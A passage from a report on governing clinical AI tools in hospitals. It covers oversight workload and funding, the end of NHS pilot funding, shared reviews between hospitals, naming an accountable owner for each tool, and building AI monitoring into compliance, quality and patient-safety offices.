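Retiring tools slows the growth in workload. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* reports ten deployments and two retirements at UW Health. If the hospital in the example retired tools at that rate, one for every five it approved, it would have 260 live tools after five years and need 4,320 hours, 80 percent more than at the start. The workload stops growing only when the hospital retires as many tools as it adds, or spends less time on each.

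A hospital can sensibly spend less time on some tools if it chooses them by risk. A Stanford-style audit of all 300 tools every year, at 75 hours each, would take 22,500 hours, the work of more than 12 full-time staff. But if only 30 of the tools could do serious harm, the hospital could spend 75 hours on each of those and five hours on each of the other 270. The total would be 3,600 hours, the same as spending 12 hours on every tool.

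Software can also cut the time. One company told Parker and colleagues about tools that could automate monitoring for drift. If they halved the monitoring time in the example, the programme would need 3,000 hours after five years instead of 4,800. Somebody would still have to find out why an alert rate had doubled, and the hospital would have to pay for the software and check that it worked.

The growth in the example is plausible. CommonSpirit went from about 200 AI tools to 260 in nine months. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5 percent of US hospitals in a 2024 survey had generative AI built into their record system, and another 24.7 percent planned to add it within a year. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Got cash for the AI babysitter?*, Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, asks whether AI would be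 viable if it raised the cost of care by 20 percent. At any sizeable hospital, the staff costs in the example would add far less than that hypothetical figure, but they are still large enough for a finance director to question every year.

### Richer hospitals do more testing

The largest study to link money with oversight, published by Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, used 2,425 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. The University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases* reports that about 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had tested their models for accuracy on their own data and 44 percent had tested them for bias.

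According to MedTech Dive, these two percentages refer to the 1,696 hospitals that used models, not to all 2,425 in the sample. Those 1,696 hospitals are 70 percent of the sample, so the 65 percent is probably a weighted national estimate. The figures imply that about 40 percent of all hospitals used predictive models and had tested their accuracy locally, while about 25 percent used models without doing so.

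Hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a health system or had built their own models. Rural hospitals and those in deprived areas were less likely to use models at all, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The poorest hospitals are therefore under-represented in the 61 percent.

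Expertise could explain much of the link between money and testing. A hospital that built its own model already employs data scientists, who can test it. The Association of Health Care Journalists lists other reasons the researchers suggested for skipping a thorough evaluation: cost, lack of technical capacity, lack of financial incentive, underestimating the possible harm, and a belief that testing isn't required. More money would help with the first three but would do little for a hospital that sees no need to test.

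Later data suggest that the 61 percent may overstate how much hospitals test their AI models. ASTP's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025), from the US government's health IT office, found that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66 percent in 2023. Most of them tested for accuracy and bias and did some checking after launch, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. A hospital could be counted as testing even if it tested only one of 20 models.

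Small hospitals also have too few patients to check some models quickly, a problem that money alone can't solve. Lu and colleagues calculated that they needed 176 patients to check whether a model predicted roughly the right number of cases when a fifth of patients had the outcome. The number needed depends on how common the outcome is, not on the hospital's size. By the same formula, a condition that affects 4 percent of patients would require about 1,060. A rural hospital with 1,000 admissions a year would need more than a year to collect them, and the vendor might have updated the model by then.

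Advice to rural hospitals doesn't always account for the work involved. The American Hospital Association's Microsoft-sponsored guide, *Closing the Digital Divide*, says that many of them lack the patient numbers, expertise and resources to maintain AI models, but it also recommends that they require every AI tool to be revalidated each year. At 75 hours a tool, a hospital with 20 tools would need 1,500 hours a year, most of a full-time job. If the vendor did the revalidation, the hospital would save that time but depend on a company with an interest in the result.

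### How far volunteers can go

Many programmes begin with volunteers who care about the work. Health systems told Parker and colleagues in 2024 that oversight could not keep relying on them, but worried that they could not afford to hire staff, train existing staff or build the necessary infrastructure. These views come from a small group of systems, most of them large and well equipped. Parker and colleagues did not compare paid and volunteer programmes, and there is better evidence on staffing from hospital antibiotic programmes.

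In the illustrative programme, relying on volunteers might fail only after several years. If 12 committee members shared its 2,400 hours a year equally, each would give 200 hours, or about four hours a week, which a keen doctor might manage. After five years, each member's share would be eight hours a week, a full working day on top of seeing patients. Some members would resign, leaving more work for the rest.

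Work described as "volunteer" can also be work that somebody else is paying for. When a nurse checks alerts during a shift, the hospital still pays the nurse, and the ward gets less of the nurse's time. The ward manager may accept this for a pilot but object when it becomes permanent. A programme can measure this labour by asking everyone involved to record their hours for one month. The executive sponsor can then take the total to the finance director.

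### Where the money could come from

In the 2023 survey of Scottsdale Institute members, only eight of the 27 health systems that answered the question had a dedicated budget for predictive models. The others presumably pay from existing budgets, and each possible source can run out for different reasons.

**The IT budget** is the obvious first source of money for oversight, since IT staff already maintain the software and can get at its data. But AI adds costs there without adding income. *Why AI is good for our health but may hurt our wallets* (2024) gives the example of an ambient scribe licence, which insurers don't pay for because it is not medical care. Jennifer McCaney, chief innovation officer at UCLA Health, told the Los Angeles meeting that the system's IT workforce had grown from under 300 before 2013 to more than 1,000, while payments for care had not kept up. This growth shows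 how many demands oversight would compete with, though it is not a cost of AI oversight, since most of those staff do other work. When a cyberattack or a record-system upgrade needs staff, a fairness audit can be postponed repeatedly because the delay causes no immediate harm.

A hospital's quality department has a steadier income because payers and regulators require its reports. The 4,800 hours in the example are less than 5 percent of the 100,000 hours that Boussina cites for quality reporting at one hospital, so the department could in principle absorb them. Its staff know how to investigate errors but may not know how to test a model. Their time is also already committed to measures the hospital must report, so voluntary AI checks would be among the easiest things to cut.

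Funding from a charge on each AI project can grow with the number of tools, but only if the charge recurs. Suppose the hospital charges each project once, for 30 hours of review and the first 12 hours of monitoring. With 40 projects a year, the charge pays for 1,680 hours annually. By year five the programme needs 4,800, so about two-thirds of the work has no funding. A yearly charge for every live tool would cover the shortfall and give departments a reason to retire tools they no longer use.

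Charges can distort decisions too. If only approved projects pay, the committee loses income whenever it refuses a tool, so the hospital should charge for the review whatever the outcome. Departments might also avoid the charge by describing an AI tool as a routine upgrade. Some free tools have no project to charge, but they still need review. Doctors at City of Hope, a cancer centre, like an AI search tool called OpenEvidence partly because it is free, the centre's chief AI officer said.

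Research grants suit work that nobody has done before, such as Stanford's patient panel or its first audits. They are a poor fit for routine monitoring, such as yearly checks of a sepsis alert, because funders want new findings and these checks rarely produce any. Grants also end on a fixed date, so a hospital that uses one to hire its only data scientist needs to know before the appointment which budget will pay the salary afterwards.

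A mix of funding sources would probably last longest. The hospital could pay a small permanent team from its operating budget, so that reviews and urgent checks continue in a bad financial year, and use yearly charges to cover the monitoring that grows with each tool. No study has compared these arrangements, so this judgement is based on how each funding source tends to fail.

### What happened after pilot funding in the English NHS

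In England, public money paid for AI pilots and then stopped. Patil and Stavropoulou (2026), in *Beyond the pilot phase*, interviewed 18 people from 11 companies that had won money from two national schemes to test their products in the National Health Service (NHS). The interviews ran from July 2024 to February 2025. The older scheme had funded companies in 2020 to gather evidence that would support national use.

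When the interviews took place, there were no plans to roll out any of the older scheme's products nationally. Two of the companies had stopped working in the UK. Three others had not secured further funding, and a director at one of them said the company would be "in real trouble" without progress towards national adoption within months.

Hospitals objected when they realised what the tools would cost them once the scheme stopped paying. Some had joined to learn about the technology and had neither the money nor the authority to buy it. Companies also said funders had led them to expect a route to regular NHS payment, which never appeared.

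Evaluation also suffered. External teams were supposed to assess every project, but their staff changed often, and one company was still waiting for its final report more than a year after the work ended. A hospital that kept using the product while waiting would have had to evaluate it itself or use it without an evaluation.

The schemes funded products rather than governance programmes, so the evidence is indirect. The interviewees also worked for companies that wanted to sell to the NHS, which gave them reason to blame the buyer, and the COVID-19 pandemic delayed many of the projects. Still, a hospital that hasn't planned to pay for a tool after its pilot is unlikely to have planned to pay for monitoring it.

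Organised help made a difference while it lasted. One company struggled to sign up hospitals for its project until a national team stepped in about halfway through. Signing up a hospital then took a few weeks instead of several months. An interviewee at another company described dealing with a separate information governance team at each of five NHS trusts. Much of that work could have been done once for all five.

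Before it approves a grant-funded pilot, a governance committee could guard against the same outcome by asking who will pay for the tool, and for checking it, in the year after the grant ends. If nobody can answer, the committee can still approve the pilot but set a date for switching the tool off.

### Sharing the work between hospitals

Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Palmieri and colleagues doubt that it makes sense for each to repeat the same evaluation. They compare AI tools with doctors. A hospital that hires a doctor can rely on a state licence instead of testing the doctor's competence from scratch, but no agency licenses AI tools in the same way.

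Hospitals could save many hours by sharing reviews. Suppose 20 hospitals want the same ambient scribe and each would spend 30 hours reviewing it, or 600 hours in total. If 20 of those 30 hours are for reading the vendor's documents, checking its security and negotiating standard contract terms, one team could do that part for all the hospitals. Each hospital would then spend ten hours on its own patients and workflow, and the total would fall to 220 hours.

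Some testing has to stay local, because Michigan and MetroHealth used very different thresholds for Epic's sepsis model. A shared team could make local testing cheaper by supplying the test code and a statistician. Small hospitals with similar patients could also pool their data, so that a check needing 1,060 patients takes months instead of a year. They would need to confirm that the tool didn't do badly at one hospital, since this could be hidden in the pooled result.

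Several kinds of organisation could provide the service. Parker and colleagues suggest that government could fund technical centres to advise poorer health systems and train their staff, and pay for free software to keep inventories and test tools. They also describe the Practice Network, a pilot in which experienced health systems give others individual guidance. *Bridging the Gap Between Developers and Implementers in Health AI* (2025) proposes using outside companies for training, monitoring and local governance. Vendors could also monitor their own products. McCaney predicted that health systems would choose vendors partly by how well they do this, because no health system can monitor everything it buys. However, although a vendor has the best access to its model, it also has the strongest reason to play down a fault.

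Shared services can also run out of money. Dandelion Health, a company Parker and colleagues cite as an example, offered free validation for certain AI tools through a charitable foundation's grant. This spares a poor hospital the cost but leaves it dependent on somebody else's grant. Membership fees would be steadier, especially if larger hospitals paid more. Those hospitals would need a reason to join, and the pooled data might give them one.

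Politics has complicated the larger plans. The Coalition for Health AI proposed a network of private laboratories that would vet algorithms for hospitals. Palmieri and colleagues report that the Biden administration favoured the approach and the Trump administration opposed it. Critics feared that a coalition with many industry members would become an unofficial regulator and protect the dominant vendors. A regional group of hospitals that shares reviews would raise this concern less, because its members buy the tools rather than sell them.

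For some hospitals, the affordable option may be to use less AI. Cohen told Harvard Gazette that many would first have to decide whether to adopt it at all. A small hospital can make that decision tool by tool, using the cost formula to work out how many tools its staff hours can cover. One half-time employee provides about 900 hours a year, which on the illustrative figures covers ten reviews and the monitoring of 50 live tools. To add a 51st, the hospital would have to retire one or fund more hours.

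## Who is accountable for a tool after it is approved

A hospital can pay for monitoring and still have nobody who must act on the results. Suppose an analyst notices that a sepsis alert has started to miss cases and reports this to a committee that next meets in five weeks. The alert keeps running in the meantime, because the analyst has no authority to change it and nobody with that authority knows about the problem.

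Accountability for an AI tool means a named person must answer for how the tool performs and has the power to act when it goes wrong. A ward manager who has to answer for an alert but can't get it changed will just be blamed when it fails. A chief information officer can have any software switched off, but probably won't know when one tool out of 200 has failed.

### Tasks, liability and approval

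Responsibility for a task is narrower than accountability for a tool. The analyst who runs a monthly accuracy check is responsible for doing it properly, but a colleague can take over the check without changing who is accountable for the tool. The accountable person can delegate nearly all of the work but still has to make sure somebody does it.

Legal liability concerns who pays after a patient is harmed. Clinicians interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* didn't know whether liability would fall on the clinician who accepted an AI recommendation, the hospital that approved the tool, its developer or the regulator. Courts may take years to settle this, but a hospital can decide now who will check the tool. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* acknowledges that doing so may leave the legal question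 open.

A committee approves a tool as a group, on one date, with the evidence available then. Some people like sharing the decision. A computer scientist quoted in *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) said that with the right mix of people in the room, a team that got a decision wrong could "share the blame together". That may make it easier to approve a difficult tool, but it leaves nobody responsible for responding when the tool fails.

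Whoever is accountable for a tool also needs a deadline for responding to evidence that it performs poorly. Researchers at an academic medical centre found that Epic's first sepsis model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while alerting on 18 percent of all hospitalised patients. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* points out that publishing this result did not oblige any named party, at Epic or at the hospitals using the model, to respond by a set time. Each hospital had to decide whether to act on the finding.

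### Most US hospitals name several accountable parties

In its 2024 IT survey, the American Hospital Association asked for the first time who was accountable for evaluating a hospital's predictive models. Hospitals could choose more than one answer, and 74 percent of the 1,587 that used such models did, according to the federal brief on the results. The most common answer was a committee or task force specifically for predictive AI, at 66 percent, followed by department leaders at 60 percent. Hospitals also named an existing committee, such as the one for clinical decision support (56 percent), a senior executive (55 percent) and IT staff (41 percent). Only 3 percent chose "none of the above".

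Thirty-eight percent of the hospitals named at least four parties, including 13 percent that named all five. Only 23 percent named one.

The hospitals also reported what share of their models they had evaluated on their own data:

| Check, 2024 | All or most models | Some or few models | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Performance after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

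In total, 82 percent of hospitals had checked at least some of their models for accuracy, 74 percent for bias and 79 percent for performance after launch (the last figure differs from the table because of rounding). The totals for accuracy and bias had barely changed since 2023, when they were 80 and 73 percent. But hospitals were checking more of their models. The share that had checked all or most of them rose from 63 to 71 percent for accuracy and from 44 to 57 percent for bias. The 2023 survey had no question about checks after launch.

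The last column of the table is the most worrying. Respondents at 18 percent of hospitals didn't know whether their models had been checked after launch. Only 3 percent said that nobody on the list was accountable for evaluation, so roughly 15 percent or more had an accountable party but couldn't say whether the checks were happening. The respondent was usually the chief information officer, or whoever else knew most about the hospital's IT, and a colleague in another department may have known the answer. Even so, the results of any checks evidently weren't reaching someone who should have seen them.

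These are self-reports from about half of the hospitals the association approached. Many belong to the same health systems, so the answers of 20 hospitals may describe one central committee. Among hospitals outside a system, 38 percent had checked all or most of their models after launch, compared with 62 percent of system members.

The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) repeats the accountability question but widens it from predictive models to all AI. The question is also in the 2026 survey form (American Hospital Association, 2026). Neither year's answers seem to be public yet. The new wording will make them harder to compare with the 2024 answers, because a hospital that set up a committee for generative AI could now tick the committee box for the first time without having changed how it oversees its predictive models.

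### Thorough checking or no clear owner

A hospital that lists several accountable parties may be checking its tools thoroughly, or it may have nobody in particular responsible for each tool. Suppose two hospitals each tick four boxes on the form. At the first, every tool has a named owner in a clinical department, IT staff watch the data, a committee reviews the results and a senior executive settles disputes. At the second, the same four parties have a general duty to evaluate AI, and each assumes the others are doing it. Both hospitals give the same answers because the form has no box for a named person for each tool and no question about who can switch a tool off.

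The federal brief leans towards the favourable interpretation. It compares hospitals' arrangements with the "three lines of defence" that banks use for their financial models, in which front-line staff manage the risk, a separate team oversees them and internal auditors check both. The banks' method depends on giving each group a different job, so the comparison fits the first hospital but not the second.

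Owens and colleagues asked 21 experts, including clinicians, computer scientists and lawyers, who should monitor AI tools, and found that they often pointed to somebody else. One computer scientist thought that machine learning researchers shouldn't do it, suggested the hospital's IT team, and then decided that IT was too overwhelmed by old software. A legal expert objected to leaving the job to doctors, comparing this to sending a whole football team off the pitch except for the goalkeeper.

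Another interviewee had worked in a hospital IT department where a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. Nobody noticed until a researcher saw that the data made no sense. Presumably the laboratory, the IT department and the doctors who ordered the tests all had some responsibility for the system.

The interviewees were all involved in academic research, and many joined the study through personal contacts and recommendations. The study therefore shows that in some places nobody is responsible for monitoring, but it doesn't show how common this is.

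One interviewee suggested the hospital laboratory director as a model for fixing the problem. US law requires each certified hospital laboratory to appoint a director, who is the single point of contact for its tests. The director can delegate work but must document that the laboratory validates and oversees its tests, including those FDA has already approved. This is close to the definition of accountability above, with the important addition that inspectors check the records. However, having a director does not guarantee correct results, since the laboratory with six months of wrong results presumably had one if it was in the United States.

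*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 scoping review, also supports clear ownership. It found that monitoring was easier to act on when hospitals linked it to corrective steps and to people who could interpret the results. But this theme comes from descriptions of individual projects, and no study seems to have compared hospitals that name an owner for each tool with hospitals that don't. The 2024 survey data would allow a rough first test of whether hospitals with one accountable party do more checking after launch than hospitals with four, if researchers adjusted for hospital size and system membership.

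### How Duke-Margolis would divide the work

The most detailed recent proposal comes from Joyce and colleagues, who drew on a September 2025 workshop with health systems, AI companies and regulators. In outline, it works like this:

1. The hospital's governance committee lists the duties that somebody must own for every tool. They include putting safeguards in place, reading monitoring results, reviewing safety reports, managing new versions and making the final decisions about safety.
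2. A deployment team forms around the tool. Its business owner knows the clinical work that the tool will affect, and its technology owner knows the software. If the hospital built the tool, one of the developers usually becomes the technology owner. If it bought the tool, it still needs a technology owner on its own staff, often somebody from IT.
3. The deployment team tests the tool and writes a risk plan and a monitoring plan. These set out what the team will measure, which results should trigger action, how to pause the tool and how clinicians will work without it.
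4. A separate governance team reviews the plans, asks for changes if necessary and reports to the committee. If possible, nobody belongs to both teams.
5. The tool goes into the inventory, along with the conditions for using it and the name of whoever is accountable for it.
6. After launch, staff compare the tool's results with the agreed thresholds. They also triage safety reports, which means sorting them by severity and working out whether the tool played a part. In some health systems, an AI specialist reads every report that might involve an AI tool.
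7. Serious problems go to the governance committee and, if necessary, to senior leaders, who can use the plans already made for pausing, changing or retiring the tool.
8. When an owner changes jobs, the hospital gives the role to somebody else. When the vendor changes the tool, it may have to go through review again.

The proposal consists of expert recommendations, and Joyce and colleagues give no figures on whether hospitals that follow it catch more problems. At step 6, they let either the deployment team or the governance team do the work after launch, as long as the hospital makes clear which. This flexibility is sensible because a small hospital may have only one person who can read the results. But if a hospital copies the plan without choosing a team, each team may expect the other to do the monitoring.

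When a tool has both a business owner and a technology owner, each may leave a problem to the other. If an alert goes wrong, the business owner may see it as a software fault, while the technology owner may see it as a clinical decision. The hospital can avoid this by making the business owner accountable for the whole tool and requiring the technology owner to pause it when ordered to.

The business owner may also be the tool's champion, and Joyce and colleagues treat the two roles as much the same. Because a champion may be slow to switch the tool off, it would help to let either the business owner or the governance team pause it at once, but to let only the governance committee restart it after a serious fault. Pausing a tool for a weekend usually causes few problems if the ward has a tested fallback, while restarting one that still has a fault could harm patients.

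Duke Health, where one of the proposal's authors works, has a version of this arrangement. Each tool has a clinical owner and a model owner. When somebody flags a safety report as involving AI, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the governance team join the owners to look for the cause. The reviewer records the problem's severity and cause, the owners fix it, and the most serious cases go to the leaders of AI governance. A separate register collects minor complaints, such as a tool that is awkward to use. Joyce and her co-authors don't report how many problems Duke has found this way or how quickly the owners fixed them.

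Bryan Health, another system described in the same paper, has so far focused more on approval. Five groups, covering clinical care, IT and security, law and compliance, quality, and data, have each written 12 questions, so a full review involves 60 questions before a tool is launched. In March 2026 Bryan was still working out its criteria for checking tools after launch.

### An alert falls silent

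Suppose a hospital uses an alert that warns nurses when a patient is getting worse. It goes off about 40 times a day across 20 wards. On Saturday night, IT staff install an upgrade to the record system that renames the field holding each patient's breathing rate. The alert's software can no longer find the rate, so it stops producing scores and alerts. No error message appears, because every program is still running.

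*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions in hospital alerts, including alerts that failed to appear when they should have. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists IT releases among the common causes of such malfunctions.

The nurses would find it hard to notice that alerts have stopped, because each ward normally gets only about two a day, or one per 12-hour shift. If alerts arrive at random, 37 percent of shifts have none, so a shift without alerts seems normal. Some staff may even welcome the silence. A clinician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, didn't think the sepsis flag there had ever helped them catch a new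 case.

Someone who can see the alert count for the whole hospital can detect a failure much more easily. At 40 alerts a day, the chance of going six hours without one is about 1 in 22,000. Even allowing for quieter nights, that person could be fairly sure by Sunday morning that something had broken.

If the hospital relies on a committee alone, nobody is watching that count. On Thursday, a doctor finds a patient who has been getting worse for hours and asks why there was no alert. The IT help desk confirms that the software is running. The doctor emails the committee chair, who adds the problem to the agenda for a meeting in three weeks. The committee could suspend the alert, but only as a group, and IT staff don't want to change a clinical tool without a clinician's approval. Meanwhile, nurses on the other 19 wards still take the lack of an alert as a good sign.

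Suppose a single conscientious owner has an 80 percent chance of checking the count on Sunday. If the AI committee, the chief medical information officer, the head of nursing and the IT department are all accountable instead, whether the odds of noticing a problem improve depends on how each behaves when it knows about the other three.

| Each party's chance of checking | Chance that at least one of the four checks |
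|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 33% | 80% |
| 10% | 34% |

If the four act independently and each has more than about a one-in-three chance of checking, the check is more likely to happen than with the single owner. It is much less likely to happen if each leaves the job to the others.

Once someone notices the fault, someone also has to warn the nurses who depend on the alert. Suppose an IT analyst spots the fault on Monday and tells the head of nursing and the chief medical information officer. The head of nursing expects the chief medical information officer to warn the wards, because the fault is in the software. The chief medical information officer expects the head of nursing to do it, because the warning is for nurses. By Tuesday, nobody has told the nurses that the alert is broken.

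With one named owner, the hospital could handle the same fault in a morning. Suppose the owner is the senior nurse who runs the team that responds to deteriorating patients. After six hours without an alert, an automatic message goes to the owner and a deputy. The owner declares the alert out of service, so nurses know that a lack of alerts doesn't mean patients are stable, and tells every ward to go back to scoring patients by hand, as the monitoring plan requires. The technology owner then reconnects the missing field and runs Saturday's patient data through the software to check that the right alerts appear. The governance committee's chair, using emergency powers delegated by the committee, reviews the test and allows the restart.

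In this version, the automatic message, the deputy and the fallback plan matter as much as the owner. A committee that received the same message would also have known about the fault by Sunday morning, but no member would have had a duty to respond. If the owner had left in March without a replacement or a deputy, the message would have gone to a mailbox nobody read, and the hospital would have been worse off than with four parties, one of which might have found the fault by luck. The safest arrangement is probably one owner supported by other people with different jobs, and a hospital with that arrangement could still tick four boxes on the survey.

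### What radiologists say about monitoring

*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) reports interviews with 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States between April and June 2024. Ten were not monitoring any AI, even though radiology ought to be ahead of other specialties, with 777 of the 1,016 AI-enabled devices that FDA had cleared by December 2024. Many of the radiologists' projects were still in early testing, so this was not always neglect. Those who had evaluated tools mostly compared the AI's results with radiologists' reports by hand.

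The interviews suggest a named owner would also need clear rules for what to report. One radiologist said the field still had to define an "AI adverse event" before anybody could set up a system for reporting one. Doctors already have an established way to report the harmful effects of drugs.

Some departments give radiologists a button to agree or disagree with the AI's result. Radiologists told Chow and colleagues that people don't always press it when they are busy, and one said people tend to click only when the AI is wrong, so the clicks can't give a reliable error rate. The button also wouldn't help with a silent alert, because radiologists would see nothing to disagree with.

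One UK radiologist said that many NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, had no AI committee and didn't know "what the committee means" or who should sit on it. This is one person's impression, but in a 2023 census of UK radiology, 54 percent of trusts or health boards were already using AI tools in clinical practice.

Another radiologist wanted regional imaging networks to take over AI governance so that each trust didn't have to find its own experts. A third worried that decisions made higher up might not suit an individual trust. Both could be satisfied if the network evaluated tools and wrote the monitoring plans, while each trust named a person who could withdraw a tool the same day.

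Naming a tool owner is of little use if the hospital gives them no time for the work. One radiologist had done it "voluntarily without getting paid" and without recognition of the hours. Elsewhere, local AI leads had time in their job plans to review cases that colleagues flagged, explain the errors to other users and report them to the vendor. These leads are closer to being tool owners, although it isn't clear whether they could stop a tool from being used.

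The sample was only 16 radiologists, all with experience of AI or an interest in it. The interviewer worked for a radiology AI company at the time and already knew nine of them. Radiologists with less interest in AI probably know even less about who monitors it.

### What the vendor monitors and what it can't see

Most of the radiologists thought vendors and hospitals should share the monitoring, and several thought the hospital should do more of it because it has the duty of care to patients. One did not want vendors to "mark their own homework".

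The law makes vendors responsible for some of the monitoring. Makers of medical devices must keep monitoring their products after selling them, and the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on it throughout its life. But much of that data has to come from hospitals, and *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* criticises the Act for relying too heavily on them to report. Hospitals therefore need someone to send the data and read what the vendor sends back.

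Either the vendor or the hospital can cause this exchange to fail. One radiologist told Chow and colleagues that the vendor had offered no advice on monitoring and no way to send feedback. Another said the hardest part was getting agreement on which patient data the hospital could share. In the silent alert example, the vendor doesn't know that the hospital has renamed a field. A hospital can also be unaware that a vendor has changed its tool, because FDA now lets vendors make certain changes to an AI device without a new application if it has authorised the plan for those changes in advance.

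The hospital and vendor can close some of these gaps by each naming a contact in their contract. The vendor would tell the technology owner about every update before it goes live and highlight any change that could affect patient safety, as Joyce and colleagues recommend. The technology owner would warn the vendor about upgrades to the hospital's own systems and test the alert after each one.

Liability can also discourage a hospital from monitoring at all. Owens and colleagues argue that hospitals can benefit from not knowing about a tool's failures, because the law doesn't always hold them liable for harms they say they didn't know about. This is the researchers' explanation for what they heard, and they did not measure how often it affects decisions. A hospital can reduce the temptation by committing to a monitoring plan before it approves a tool, when there are no bad results to avoid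 yet.

### When the owner leaves

Owners' names in an AI inventory go out of date quickly. Suppose a hospital has 100 tools, each with a business owner and a technology owner, and 15 percent of owners change jobs each year. If nobody updates the inventory, only about 38 tools will still have both original owners after three years, and about 15 will have neither. The inventory will still look complete because every entry will list two names.

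People who leave also take knowledge with them. An informatics specialist told Owens and colleagues that keeping staff was the hardest part of maintaining models, because junior engineers learned the work and then left for better-paid jobs. A successor needs the monitoring plan, the record of past faults and an hour or two with the previous owner before they leave.

The hospital could compare its inventory with the staff directory every month. If a tool's owner was no longer listed, the department head would automatically become the owner until someone else took over. If the tool still had no permanent owner after 30 days, the governance team would pause it wherever clinicians could safely work without it, which would give departments that wanted it back a good reason to find an owner.

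## Building AI oversight into compliance, quality and patient safety

Someone has to compare the AI inventory with the staff directory every month, and most hospitals have a compliance office that already does this kind of work. US compliance staff regularly check employees' names against the federal list of people barred from Medicare. Checking a list of AI tool owners as well would take them very little time. IHI recommends making all AI governance a routine part of the health system.

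A hospital can build AI oversight into compliance, quality and patient safety whether its AI committee is separate or merged with another. Either way, the committee evaluates the tools, while existing offices block unapproved purchases, trace patient data, investigate incidents and audit the results.

### What these offices already do

The usual model for a US compliance function comes from the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services. *AI Governance in Health Information Practice* describes a compliance programme as having written policies, a designated leader, staff training, auditing and a procedure for correcting problems. The article proposes adding AI oversight to each part instead of building a second structure.

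The quality department measures and tries to improve the results of care, such as infection and readmission rates. Patient safety staff collect reports of harm and near misses and look for the causes. Both groups look for poor patient outcomes, while compliance staff mainly check whether the hospital broke a rule.

This difference affects which AI tools each office can oversee. Suppose a hospital buys software that suggests billing codes. If the suggestions are too generous, the hospital will bill for care it didn't give, a problem compliance staff already looked for before the hospital used AI. The article recommends that certified coders confirm each suggestion before a claim goes out, and that staff audit the differences every quarter. A sepsis alert that misses most cases may not break any billing or privacy rule, so compliance staff might have no reason to notice it. The quality department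 is more likely to notice because it already tracks what happens to patients with sepsis.

### Where AI review can attach

Purchasing is the best place to start because a vendor has the most reason to cooperate before the hospital signs. In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, how they looked for bias, and whether they will tune or validate it on local patients. The contract should specify who monitors the tool, limit what the vendor may do with exported data, and let the hospital audit the vendor. The *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026), from the health industry council HSCC, addresses the difficulty of getting vendors to disclose such risks.

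Contract renewals are a useful second checkpoint. If the purchasing office insists on seeing a tool's monitoring record before paying for another three years, the hospital will find out by renewal at the latest if nobody has checked the tool. Free tools and upgrades still bypass this checkpoint.

Privacy officers examine where patient data go. *AI in Healthcare* (2026), a compliance checklist from the law firm Morgan Lewis, starts with whether the hospital has lawful authority to use the data. Under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, a hospital that gives a vendor identifiable patient data generally needs a contract requiring the vendor to protect the data. HIPAA does not cover properly de-identified data, but the Joint Commission and CHAI still advise hospitals to forbid vendors from re-identifying anyone.

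Hospitals have a strong financial reason to keep this part of the work going. According to Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*, patients have filed proposed class actions accusing providers of recording visits with ambient scribes without proper consent. Some of the state laws they rely on set damages for each visit or violation. If damages were $5,000 per visit, a clinic that had recorded 2,000 visits would face a $10 million claim.

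Incident reporting is harder to extend to AI. The Joint Commission and CHAI want hospitals to record AI errors in the systems they use for other safety events, and to share anonymised details through an independent body so that other hospitals can learn from them. If an AI tool is a medical device, US hospitals must also tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days about any death it may have contributed to.

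Reporting AI-related incidents depends on somebody noticing that AI was involved. Patients and relatives are often the first to spot harm, but Duke-Margolis (2026), a paper from Duke University's health policy institute, points out that they usually can't see the AI tools used in their care. A tick box on the incident form, "Was an AI tool involved?", has the same weakness, because a nurse who reports that a patient got antibiotics six hours late may not know that an AI tool should have sent an alert.

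Safety staff could work from the inventory instead. For each serious incident, they would list the tools that were running for that patient and look up what each produced. After a death from sepsis, for example, they would pull the patient's scores for the previous two days and see whether the alert fired. The hospital would need to keep the scores, and should arrange this before the tool goes live.

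Internal auditors check whether departments follow the hospital's own rules. Each year, they could pick ten tools from the inventory and ask the owners for the latest monitoring results and what they did in response. They should also check invoices and a list of installed software for AI tools missing from the inventory.

Finally, quality and compliance leaders can give the board its regular update on AI. They already have slots on the board's agenda, so the update doesn't depend on a director asking for it.

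### Does AI oversight inherit an office's staying power?

The argument that integration makes oversight last has four steps:

1. Compliance, quality and patient safety offices have permanent budgets, legal duties and a reporting line to the top of the hospital.
2. AI review placed inside these offices inherits all three.
3. Work that has all three usually continues when staff leave and interest fades.
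4. Integrated AI oversight will therefore last longer than a free-standing programme.

The first step is mostly true, but the second is less certain, because an office with a permanent budget may still drop a particular task. Suppose a quality department of ten people takes on 1,200 hours of AI monitoring a year without a new post. That is about 7 percent of the department's time. It can probably find those hours until a bad inspection keeps everyone busy for months. Integration protects the monitoring hours only if somebody adds them to the department's budget.

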